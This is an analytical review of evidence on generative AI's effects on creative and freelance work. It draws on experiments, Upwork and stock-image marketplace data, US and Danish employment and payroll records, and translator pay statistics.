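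In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used book publishing data to show that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025. More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text. These books were used less on average, mostly because of differences between the authors who used AI and those who didn't.

Reimers and Waldfogel also found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before the new tools appeared. This is evidence against a general collapse in established authors' publishing careers, but it doesn't rule out lower pay per book or cover the copywriting, translation and other commissions that support many writers. The surge in new books could still lower the median in the next earnings survey, even if established authors' earnings don't fall, if many people who publish with AI earn very little.

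## Experiments and freelance-market data since generative AI

Surveys of authors and illustrators depend on who chooses to reply. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can give AI to randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. Freelance platforms' records of jobs and payments avoid it too, because they don't rely on questionnaires. Both sources cover only part of an occupation, but researchers can use them to test ideas that they can't test with the surveys, such as whether skill protects a worker from AI.

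### Strong and weak workers with AI

Superstar pay depends on differences in quality, which would shrink if AI improved weak workers' output more than strong workers'.

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals, some of whom could use ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026), ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40 percent and raised the assessed quality of their work by 18 percent. People who had done less well at first gained more, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

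Faster work doesn't necessarily raise pay. A writer who needs 40 percent less time per piece can finish 67 percent more pieces in the same hours. If the price of a piece falls by 40 percent, hourly pay stays the same, but writers have as many hours of paid work as before only if customers buy 67 percent more pieces.

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar narrowing in fiction. Readers rated very short stories more highly when the writers got ideas from AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were more alike. Readers can easily swap one such story for another, and that kind of competition kept the price of stock pictures low.

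Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a larger study in 2025, of 5,172 customer-support agents in a real workplace. Marciniak reports that an AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work sometimes fell a little.

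Customer support isn't creative work, and a study of one firm can't show what happens to wages across an occupation. The firm could share the gain with its agents, serve more customers or employ fewer people. Still, in all three studies, early AI tools helped weaker workers most. Those tools used models far less capable than today's, so the results don't show whether the gap between weaker and stronger workers keeps narrowing once software can do most of a task alone.

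### What buyers pay for human work

Human workers might keep their prices even against equally good software if buyers value human work for its own sake. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea by asking people to bid for art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. Making a print the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-generated art by 21 percent.

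Suppose a human-made print and an AI-generated one are each worth $50 when there are many copies. If they were unique, the human-made print would be worth $72 and the AI-generated one $60.50. The $11.50 difference comes from exclusivity alone, so it isn't the whole premium for human work. It also doesn't help an illustrator who licenses the same picture to hundreds of customers.

Exclusivity mattered even without AI. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been paying to show off.

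Even a small contribution from AI can remove much of the premium. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes the art-print bids as evidence of contamination, because minimal AI involvement lowered them disproportionately. An artist who uses software only to clean up a background might therefore lose nearly as much as one who generates the whole picture.

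The penalty may extend to ordinary services. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites experiments by Jin Kim and three colleagues in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same. Participants thought the work had taken less effort and that the worker had contributed less to it. Freelancers who save time with AI therefore have a reason not to tell their clients.

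These experiments probably overstate how much the preference for human work is worth in practice, because researchers tell participants how the work was made, while real customers may not know or ask. McGurk and Khachaturov, who expect verified human work to command a premium, concede that market evidence is thin. One of their examples is Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated work. They say it gives early evidence of a separate market for human artists, but not of lasting higher prices.

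### Freelancers after ChatGPT and image generators

Upwork is one of the largest websites where businesses hire freelancers for short, mostly remote jobs. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers to measure what happened when generative AI arrived.

One study classed writers, proofreaders and copyeditors as exposed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It classed designers, image editors and artists as exposed to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which appeared earlier that year. The study used difference-in-differences to compare each group with freelancers in less exposed occupations, before and after the tools were released.

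| Change after release | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.8% to −1.2% |
| Writing: income per month | −5.2% | −8.3% to −2.1% |
| Images: jobs per month | −2.1% | −3.1% to −1.1% |
| Images: income per month | −5.2% | −8.9% to −1.5% |

The two groups' losses were almost the same, although the tools were released months apart and affected different kinds of work. This makes it less likely that some unrelated event caused both. The exposed and less exposed freelancers had also followed similar trends before the releases. The evidence is weaker for writers' income than for their jobs, because without control variables the estimated fall in income shrinks to 3.5 percent and is no longer statistically significant.

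*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary by the same researchers, adds that the losses were still growing six to eight months after the releases.

The true proportional losses were probably larger than the table suggests. Most freelancers had no new job in most months, so the researchers used a formula that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. With so many zeros, its results aren't ordinary percentages. Other estimates in the paper can be used to calculate the losses roughly. Writers' chance of starting a job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, against a sample average of 18 percent, so about 7 percent fewer of them found work. Those who did took 4.7 percent fewer jobs, which implies a total fall of about 11 percent in writing jobs. The same calculation gives 7 or 8 percent for image work.

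### Why top-rated freelancers weren't protected

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past income, the skill level of earlier work, hourly rate, success rate and whether they held Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. On most of these measures, the stronger freelancers did no better than the others or did worse. This does not fit a simple superstar account, which predicts that the best freelancers will gain from new technology while others lose.

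| Estimated change, by badge | Jobs | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, no badge | −1.7% | −5.4% |
| Writing, Top Rated | −4.1% | −14.1% |
| Images, no badge | −1.7% | −3.5% |
| Images, Top Rated | −2.2% | −7.4% |

The difference between the badge groups is statistically significant for writers but not for image freelancers, although image freelancers whose earlier jobs had required more skill lost significantly more. Both groups of writers also appear to have lost more income than the 5.2 percent estimated for writers as a whole, which would be impossible if that figure were a true average of the two groups. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how the comparison was set up.

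The result is similar for past income. In writing, a freelancer with twice another's past income lost roughly 1.2 percentage points more income, and in image work about 2.3 points more. The paper's text gives somewhat larger effects for every 1 percent of past income, but those figures come from a misreading of its logarithmic scale.

Hui and colleagues suggest three explanations. Top freelancers may do kinds of work that AI replaces more easily. Less skilled freelancers may be quicker to adopt AI, which would offset some of their losses. Top freelancers also charged more per job and didn't cut their prices much after the releases, so clients had more to save by replacing them. In the Brookings summary, they emphasise that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the quality of the best, so clients see less reason to pay for a strong reputation. The experiments on writers and support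 agents back this explanation, but the Upwork data can't confirm it because they don't show who used AI.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured losses. If demand fell by a tenth for everyone, a freelancer who used to find work in 50 percent of months would find it in 45 percent, a drop of five percentage points. One who used to find work in 10 percent of months would find it in 9 percent, a drop of one point. The formula mainly measures the drop in percentage points, so the busier freelancer would appear to lose about five times as much. Top-rated freelancers are probably busier, so their proportional losses may have been similar to everyone else's.

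The timing of the data has the opposite effect, because the researchers could see badges only in April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. If freelancers who lost a lot of work also lost their badges, the remaining badge holders would look better protected than they were. The evidence that top-rated freelancers weren't protected is therefore fairly strong, but it only suggests that they lost more.

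This finding doesn't refute superstar theory, because the conditions for superstar pay were largely missing. Even an excellent editor can work on only a few manuscripts at a time, and 34 percent of the freelancers in the sample held the badge, so it didn't single out stars. Autor and Thompson's account of software that takes over expert tasks fits the loss of income better, but it also predicts rising employment, and the number of writing jobs showed no sign of that.

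### Fewer job posts and more competition

Clients also advertised less work. For *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job posts on a leading freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for work that relies on manual skills. According to Hasan's account of the study in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived.

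These falls are closer to the 2 percent in Hui and colleagues' study than they seem. On the rough conversion above, writing jobs fell by about 11 percent. The studies also measure different things, since many posts never lead to a hire. Hui and colleagues' data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts before April 2023, while the other study's data still include the posts those freelancers might have answered.

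The best estimate of the effect on total pay comes from *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which found that generative AI reduced the monthly value of transactions in affected markets by 31.5 percent. Transaction value is close to a wage bill, although it covers only one part of freelancers' work. The number of available freelancers fell more slowly than demand, so each remaining job attracted more competition.

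*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the jobs left in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid. This could be a composition effect, in which average pay rises because low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose clients post 60 jobs at $200 and 40 at $2,000. If half the $200 jobs disappear, the average pay per job rises 34 percent, from $920 to $1,229. Freelancers lose 30 percent of the jobs but only 7 percent of the money, as total pay falls from $92,000 to $86,000. Beginners who relied on the small jobs would suffer most.

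According to Hasan, Ole Teutloff and five colleagues found that demand fell for some skills and rose for others. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that, across studies of freelance platforms, AI was more likely to replace language work and to complement technical work.

Higher demand for technical work doesn't necessarily help the writers who lost out. An experienced copyeditor, for example, benefits from higher demand for chatbot developers only if they can learn that work.

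Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025, 21 of whom used generative AI in their own work. One recalled an informal rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. By the time of the interview, people were designing them for $1 to $3. The freelancer blamed the drop first on inexperienced newcomers, and then on AI and template sites such as Canva.

Another freelancer said clients offered her less, saying they could do the work with AI. That threat can lower the price even if the client never carries it out. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how often.

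### A marketplace that admitted AI images

Stock images allow a cleaner test because one large marketplace accepted AI-generated images in some categories but banned them from those built around real brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel. The marketplace announced this policy, which also required sellers to label AI images, in December 2022 and put it into effect six months later. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the branded categories as the comparison group. Their data cover 1,841 search keywords and nearly 3.3 million images.

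The table converts the paper's estimates from a logarithmic scale to ordinary percentages. The paper's introduction gives the unconverted figures, as increases of 78 percent in images and 39 percent in sales.

| Effect once the site admitted AI images | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers per month | +89% | +52% to +135% |
| New images | +119% | +70% to +183% |
| New images that sold | +48% | +33% to +64% |
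| Sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −27% to −16% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −27% to −11% |
| New non-AI images that sold | −32% | −39% to −23% |

Total sales rose, but sales of non-AI images fell by about a third. The site charges the same price for every image and pays sellers 33 percent of the net price, so total payments to sellers probably rose. But the number of sellers grew faster than sales, so sales per seller fell by about 22 percent. Sales of non-AI images fell more than the number of people selling them, which implies that the remaining sellers sold about 12 percent less on average.

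Total income in an occupation can therefore grow while most of the people already in it earn less. Some of the growth may have gone to established artists who switched to AI, since the study would count an artist who stopped uploading non-AI pictures as having left the non-AI group. The study doesn't measure any artist's earnings, and its sales measure records only whether an image has ever sold.

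Many buyers bought AI images even though they could see the labels and filter those images out. The preference for human work seen in the art-print experiment evidently did little to protect these artists. A business that needs a picture for an article has less reason to care who made it than someone choosing a print for their living room.

The estimates may also include losses caused by image generators in general rather than by the site's decision to sell AI images. In the six months between the announcement and the policy change, the number of non-AI sellers had already fallen by about 16 percent and their sales by 13 percent. Goldberg and Lam think artists left because they expected competition from AI. Part of the loss may instead have come from customers generating their own pictures elsewhere, but the researchers consider this less likely because customers come to the site for images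 with clear copyright.

The branded categories aren't an ideal comparison either. Before the change, 82 percent of new images in them eventually sold, compared with 24 percent in the other categories. If photographers moved into branded pictures to escape AI, the comparison would exaggerate the losses elsewhere.

Production of non-AI images fell by about 17 percent in categories that mostly show people, compared with 23 percent in other categories. Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, which may be harder to provide for an AI-generated face. This legal requirement gave photographers some protection regardless of the quality of their work.

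The effect of generative AI on artists also depends on the form of their work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined artists on Pixiv, a Japanese-style art site, who didn't adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted much less and their work received less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style across many linked pictures. They may become more exposed as AI gets better at keeping a style consistent. Fewer posts don't necessarily mean lower income.

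### Upwork in 2026

More recent Upwork data show the same decline in writing work, along with growth in work that involves AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job posts on Upwork with what people use ChatGPT for. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers.

Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. In the following year, content writing's share of all posts dropped from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent, while the share for video and animation grew from 8.6 to 10 percent. Content writing makes up 14.5 percent of ChatGPT conversations, so many former content-writing clients may now be drafting their own text.

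Chin and colleagues divided work on Upwork into 63 categories and compared each category's ChatGPT use with the change in its share of posts. In 43 categories, the share fell where ChatGPT use was relatively heavy or rose where it was light. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. A category's share can rise even while its number of posts falls, because the total number of posts also changes.

AI-related jobs pay more mainly because they are bigger. The table compares them with other jobs in the same category and month.

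| AI-related jobs compared with others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget for a project | +52% |
| Hourly rate offered | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | +41% |

A freelancer hired by the hour for AI-related work would earn about 43 percent more from the contract, nearly all of it by working longer. The budgets and rates are those offered in clients' posts, not what freelancers receive. The comparison also doesn't show that learning AI raises a freelancer's income, because people who win such jobs may already have had scarcer skills.

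*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors on a call about the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. According to company figures it cites, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent from a year earlier, while average pay per contract fell 13 percent.

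If these figures are right, total pay from those contracts rose by about 65 percent, so the freelancers who did that work gained as a group even though each contract paid less. How much each freelancer earned depends on how many people shared the contracts. Competition for such work seems strong. Huxiu cites a 2025 study by the platform Freelancer in which generative-AI projects received 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones.

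The figures on entry-level work come from Vollna, an outside firm that counts Upwork posts. Huxiu reports that, by Vollna's count, entry-level posts fell from almost 15 percent of all posts in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number dropped from 106,485 to 75,268, or 29.3 percent, while all posts fell 19.1 percent. About two-thirds of the drop in entry-level posts therefore matches the market-wide decline, and only a third is specific to entry-level work.

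The earlier fall in the share of job posts marked entry-level is harder to dismiss. But clients choose the experience level when they post a job, so some may now ask for an expert to do work they once described as entry-level. That would still hurt beginners, who need completed jobs and good reviews to compete for better work.

Vollna's data also suggest that experience no longer guarantees higher pay. In writing, design, and sales and marketing, the median maximum hourly rate that clients advertised for experts fell by about $5 between 2024 and 2025. This fits the finding that top-rated writers weren't protected, though advertised maximums may differ from actual pay and the mix of jobs may have changed.

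Fiverr, a rival platform, shows a similar split between small and large projects. Huxiu reports that Fiverr's number of active buyers fell 21.9 percent in the year to mid-2026, while the number of customers who completed projects worth more than $1,000 rose 13 percent. Large projects could replace some of the lost income, but probably not for the freelancers who lost it.

Some of the new work is repairing what AI produces. According to Huxiu, Upwork's research found that such projects increased by 70 percent in a year. In design, there were 7.9 times as many as in 2023. Many British illustrators also said clients had asked them to redraw AI-generated pictures.

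Rajpal, drawing on interviews with freelancers, reports that clients pay less for correcting AI drafts than they once paid for writing from scratch. Translation agencies had earlier done the same, paying less for correcting machine translations than for new translations. The work can still be difficult, because an error in a fluent sentence may take longer to find than the sentence would take to translate afresh. Correction work can also reduce freelancers' future income, since they get less practice at writing when they spend the day fixing drafts.

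### Work outside the platforms

Most freelancers in these studies earned little on the platform. In Hui and colleagues' sample of writers and their comparison group, average earnings were about $181 a month, so a 5.2 percent loss was about $9 a month. Upwork must have been a small or occasional source of income for many of them. A designer who lost $50 a month there but gained $100 from a direct client would appear in the data as having lost income.

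A 2017 study by John Horton, which Hui and colleagues cite, gives some reassurance. It found that freelancers rarely worked through several platforms and that online hiring was a poor substitute for hiring elsewhere. But it predates generative AI, which gives freelancers a new reason to look for other work.

Clients' decisions are equally hard to track. A business that stops posting writing jobs on Upwork may have started using ChatGPT, moved to Fiverr, hired a full-time writer or run out of money. Upwork loses the same number of posts in each case, but writers as a group lose no income if the work has only moved. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others can't rule out a change that affects only writing, such as companies bringing their marketing in-house.

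Other gaps make the losses look too small. Hui and colleagues' data omit freelancers who closed their accounts, and these may have lost the most. ChatGPT also affected some of the comparison group, such as programmers, so the comparison misses losses they shared with the writers.

Upwork's revenue can't fill these gaps. The company earned more than $689 million from clients and freelancers in 2023, but that figure doesn't measure what clients paid for the work. If Upwork raised its fees, its revenue could grow while freelancers earned less.

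## National payroll and employment data on exposed occupations

National employment figures help show whether an occupation as a whole is losing work, which records from freelance platforms can't show. But most national figures count only employees, so they leave out much creative work. They also measure jobs much better than pay, and jobs and pay have not moved together since generative AI arrived.

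### Creative industries and white-collar occupations

US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Media employment has fallen this steeply for this long only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Every branch of the digital arts shrank, while in-person entertainment kept growing.

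Politano considers that contrast perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence. But the other causes he names would produce much the same contrast. Hollywood companies have merged, some production has moved abroad, and audiences have switched to social media creators, none of which takes work away from concert halls. Newspapers and magazines had also been cutting jobs for decades. AI's effect is hard to isolate because media companies say little about how they use it, partly to avoid public backlash and partly to protect their copyrights.

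Politano's figures cover industries rather than occupations, so they include a film studio's accountants and leave out an illustrator who works for a bank. They also don't cover pay. Film and television lost nearly a third of their jobs, so mean pay would have had to rise by more than 40 percent to keep total wages level. Total wages therefore almost certainly fell, but median pay for those who kept their jobs could have risen or fallen.

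Exposed occupations as a group look much healthier. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares occupations by their "AI applicability", a score other researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. An occupation scores highly if people successfully use Copilot for a large share of its work. The last row of the table adjusts the paper's pay figures for the 23 percent rise in consumer prices over the period.

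| | 38 occupations with the highest scores | 35 occupations with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2019 | 8.28 million | 3.97 million |
| Jobs, 2024 | 8.62 million | 3.91 million |
| Change in jobs | +4% | −1% |
| Average annual pay, 2019 | $63,363 | $56,220 |
| Average annual pay, 2024 | $77,138 | $70,363 |
| Change in average pay | +22% | +25% |
| Change after inflation | −1% | +2% |

High-scoring occupations gained jobs, but their average pay only roughly kept up with prices. More than half of the job growth came by 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and employment fell slightly in 2024. The paper is therefore good evidence against mass job losses up to 2024, but weak evidence that AI raised anyone's pay. It also reports averages rather than medians.

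These results are compatible with Politano's. The high-scoring group includes sales and customer service, which employ far more people than the arts. Even if all 200,000 lost creative jobs had been in these 38 occupations, they would have amounted to only about 2 percent of the group's employment. The paper's data stop in 2024, while Politano's run into the summer of 2026. The paper also uses an employer survey that omits the self-employed, so a fall in freelance commissions wouldn't show up.

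Occupations within the group did very differently. Employment of proofreaders fell 33 percent between 2019 and 2024, and employment of telemarketers fell 51 percent. Average pay in both occupations rose 22 percent, about as much as prices, so proofreaders' total pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a third even though their average real pay held steady. Technical writers have the same applicability score as proofreaders, yet their employment grew 9 percent, so a high score evidently doesn't predict whether an occupation will shrink.

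*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. The study used a version of difference-in-differences that weights the comparison occupations so that their earlier trend matches that of the exposed ones. Part of the rise could be a composition effect if employers hired fewer beginners, who usually earn least.

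### Young workers in US payroll records

Payroll records show that employers have hired fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American firms. The latest version, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

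Total employment at these firms grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group grew about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with the other three. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall.

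The 19 percent figure may overstate the loss of work. If a graduate who would have become a junior copywriter takes a restaurant job instead, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one, so the gap counts the same person twice. The 11 percent fall avoids this double counting, but it leaves out any growth that exposed jobs might otherwise have had.

Firms made the change mainly by hiring less, and the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell. An occupation's median pay can miss the effect of reduced hiring, because it doesn't include people who never get a first job.

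Base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for composition effects by separately examining people who stayed with the same firm and new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. Since pay per person barely diverged, young people's total base pay in exposed jobs must have fallen behind by roughly as much as their employment did.

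These pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change wages. In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing simple tasks and losing expert ones have opposite effects on pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that these effects may be cancelling out.

Data on how people use AI make it more plausible that AI caused the fall in jobs. Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the software. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. Occupations where people mostly work with Claude had no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.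 Higher interest rates or a general slump in technology hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, and the results hold when the researchers exclude technology firms.

There are still three substantial objections to blaming AI for the whole gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves describe their results as descriptive rather than causal:

- Exposed occupations were already on a different path. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose 13 points relative to the least exposed group by mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points further, so the end of a pandemic boom can't explain everything.
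- Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. Adjusting for the share of graduates cuts the estimated decline from 18 points to 9, and the smaller estimate is only marginally significant. But AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.
- The decline is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points at the ADP firms but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a 95 percent interval from a 5.5-point decline to a 1.1-point gain.

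The last objection is the most serious for estimating national job losses. ADP's firms are larger than average and have more exposed jobs, and new businesses may be hiring some of the people these firms turn away. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the gap at the ADP firms has widened since. The ADP records are therefore fairly strong evidence that many established firms now hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs, but the size of the national decline and AI's share in it remain uncertain.

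### Chatbot users in Denmark

If AI is behind the fall in entry-level jobs, firms that use it should have cut those jobs most. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark, where they could link survey answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. Their late-2024 survey reached about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, across 11 exposed occupations including journalists, marketing professionals, software developers and customer support specialists.

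They used difference-in-differences to compare people who used chatbots with similar people in the same occupation who didn't. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers didn't, but that gap existed before ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no detectable difference to average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. No occupation had a significant change in earnings either, although those estimates are much less precise.

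Total hours, wage bills and entry-level jobs also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Entry-level employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, as in the United States. Across the 11 occupations, young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that the workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline, less than a quarter.

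The design can miss losses that users and non-users share. Suppose AI lowers the price of marketing copy so much that every marketing professional's pay falls 5 percent, whether or not they use a chatbot. The two groups' earnings would still move together, so the estimated effect would be zero. A firm might also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both problems with studies of this kind, and add that firms choose whether to adopt AI and that researchers measure adoption poorly.

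Humlum and Vestergaard answer the first problem reasonably well. The 11 occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5 percent of people who didn't use chatbots said that AI hadn't affected their earnings. A large general loss of pay by the end of 2024 is therefore unlikely, though a loss confined to a small occupation could go unnoticed in that total. They answer the problem of anticipation less well, and concede that hiring freezes unrelated to actual adoption may explain some of the missing entry-level jobs.

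The Danish records also leave out freelancers, because they cover only employees. If a magazine replaces its freelance illustrators with an image generator, its own staff may keep the same hours and pay. The study would then correctly find no effect on the staff but miss the illustrators' lost work.

Between November 2022 and December 2024, earnings grew 12 percentage points more for Danish chatbot users who changed occupation than for other Danish workers. These users tended to move into better-paid work, but there were too few of them to raise the average pay of all chatbot users. People who move to better jobs usually earn more whether or not they use AI, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was due to AI.

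The American and Danish studies both found that pay had changed little. They differ more on why there are fewer entry-level jobs, partly because one compares occupations that AI could affect and the other compares firms that had adopted it. The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data, and AI improved greatly in that time.

### Translators since Google Translate

Software's effect on translators can be studied over a longer period because useful translation tools arrived well before ChatGPT. Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Their VoxEU article, *Lost in translation* (2025), reports that demand for foreign language skills in other jobs also fell.

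Places where people use translation apps may differ in other ways, such as how many immigrants live there. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects use of the app but should have no other connection with translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both supported the link between the app and lower employment.

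Frey puts the total effect at about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew over that period. It had 58,400 jobs, including the self-employed, in the 2010 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, and about 78,300 by 2023, according to the trade publication Slator. With the additional 28,000, it would have had about 106,000. The Bureau had projected 42 percent growth between 2010 and 2020, and growth at that pace through 2023 would have brought the total to about 92,000. Frey's estimate therefore looks rather high, unless demand for translation grew faster than the Bureau expected.

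The next table gives official figures for employed interpreters and translators, with pay and wage bills in 2025 dollars. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer surveys for 2007, 2011, 2020 and 2021, from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and from the 2025 edition of *Interpreters and Translators*. Mean pay for 2025 is a rough estimate that assumes the ratio of mean to median pay was the same as in 2023.

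| | Employees | Median hourly pay | Mean annual pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 33,680 | $27.99 | $64,700 | $2.18 billion |
| 2011 | 47,950 | $30.39 | $72,400 | $3.47 billion |
| 2020 | 56,920 | $31.30 | $72,300 | $4.12 billion |
| 2021 | 52,170 | $28.06 | $69,400 | $3.62 billion |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $29.01 | $66,700 | $3.44 billion |
| 2025 | about 53,200 | $28.93 | about $66,500 | about $3.5 billion |

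Between 2020 and 2025, employed translators' real median pay fell 8 percent, their number fell about 7 percent and their wage bill fell about 14 percent. The fall in real median pay is smaller when measured from earlier years, at about 6 percent from 2018, when the median was $49,930 a year according to Slator, and 5 percent from 2011.

Generative AI can't have caused most of this, because the whole fall in the median happened between 2020 and 2021. The real median has been roughly flat since ChatGPT's release. A 10 percent drop in one year is also too abrupt to come only from pay cuts, especially in a survey that pools three years of data. Changes in who had a job, or in how the survey measured pay, probably contributed.

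Translators' pay has also fallen relative to other workers' pay. Their median pay was 29 percent above the median for all occupations in 2018 and 18 percent above it in 2025. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Both comparisons can be right, because mean pay across the economy is well above the median. In 2025 the mean for all employees was roughly $70,000, somewhat more than the estimated mean for translators.

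Official figures probably understate the harm to text translators because they group translators and interpreters together. Many interpreters work in hospitals, schools and courts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow. If interpreters' pay held steady while translators' pay fell, the combined median would understate the fall.

The payroll figures also leave out the self-employed, who seem to have lost more work recently than employees. The Bureau's total, which includes them, fell from 78,300 jobs in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025, while the self-employed share fell from 32 to 28 percent. That implies that the number of self-employed translators and interpreters fell by about a sixth, from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees barely changed. These estimates are approximate because the percentages are rounded and the Bureau may have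 revised its methods. They fit the decline in freelance translation projects on online platforms and the lost work that British translators reported in surveys.

Freelance rates have fallen much further than employees' pay in the cases the Financial Times describes. One agency paid $5 per minute of video for subtitles translated from scratch, then cut the rate to $1.50 when it had translators correct machine translations instead. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Some experienced translators refuse this work, and less skilled people take it. This resembles Autor and Thompson's account of software taking over expert tasks, except that the number of jobs has fallen too. These cases come from a few interviews, which can't establish what the median freelancer earns.

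Frey reports that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Prices rose about 18 percent over those years, so real revenue fell by about 6 percent. The figures don't show how much of the revenue went to translators.

### Where jobs or median pay have fallen

Among the groups these national sources cover, only interpreters and translators have a documented fall in median pay. Some, but not all, of the other groups have lost jobs.

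| Group | Jobs | Pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in the median** | | |
| Employed US interpreters and translators, 2020–25 | −7% | Median −8%, all of it by 2021 |
| **Fall in jobs only** | | |
| US film and television, past four years | Nearly −33% | No figures |
| US publishing, past four years | More than 70,000 lost | No figures |
| US proofreaders, 2019–24 | −33% | Mean about unchanged |
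| US telemarketers, 2019–24 | −51% | Mean about unchanged |
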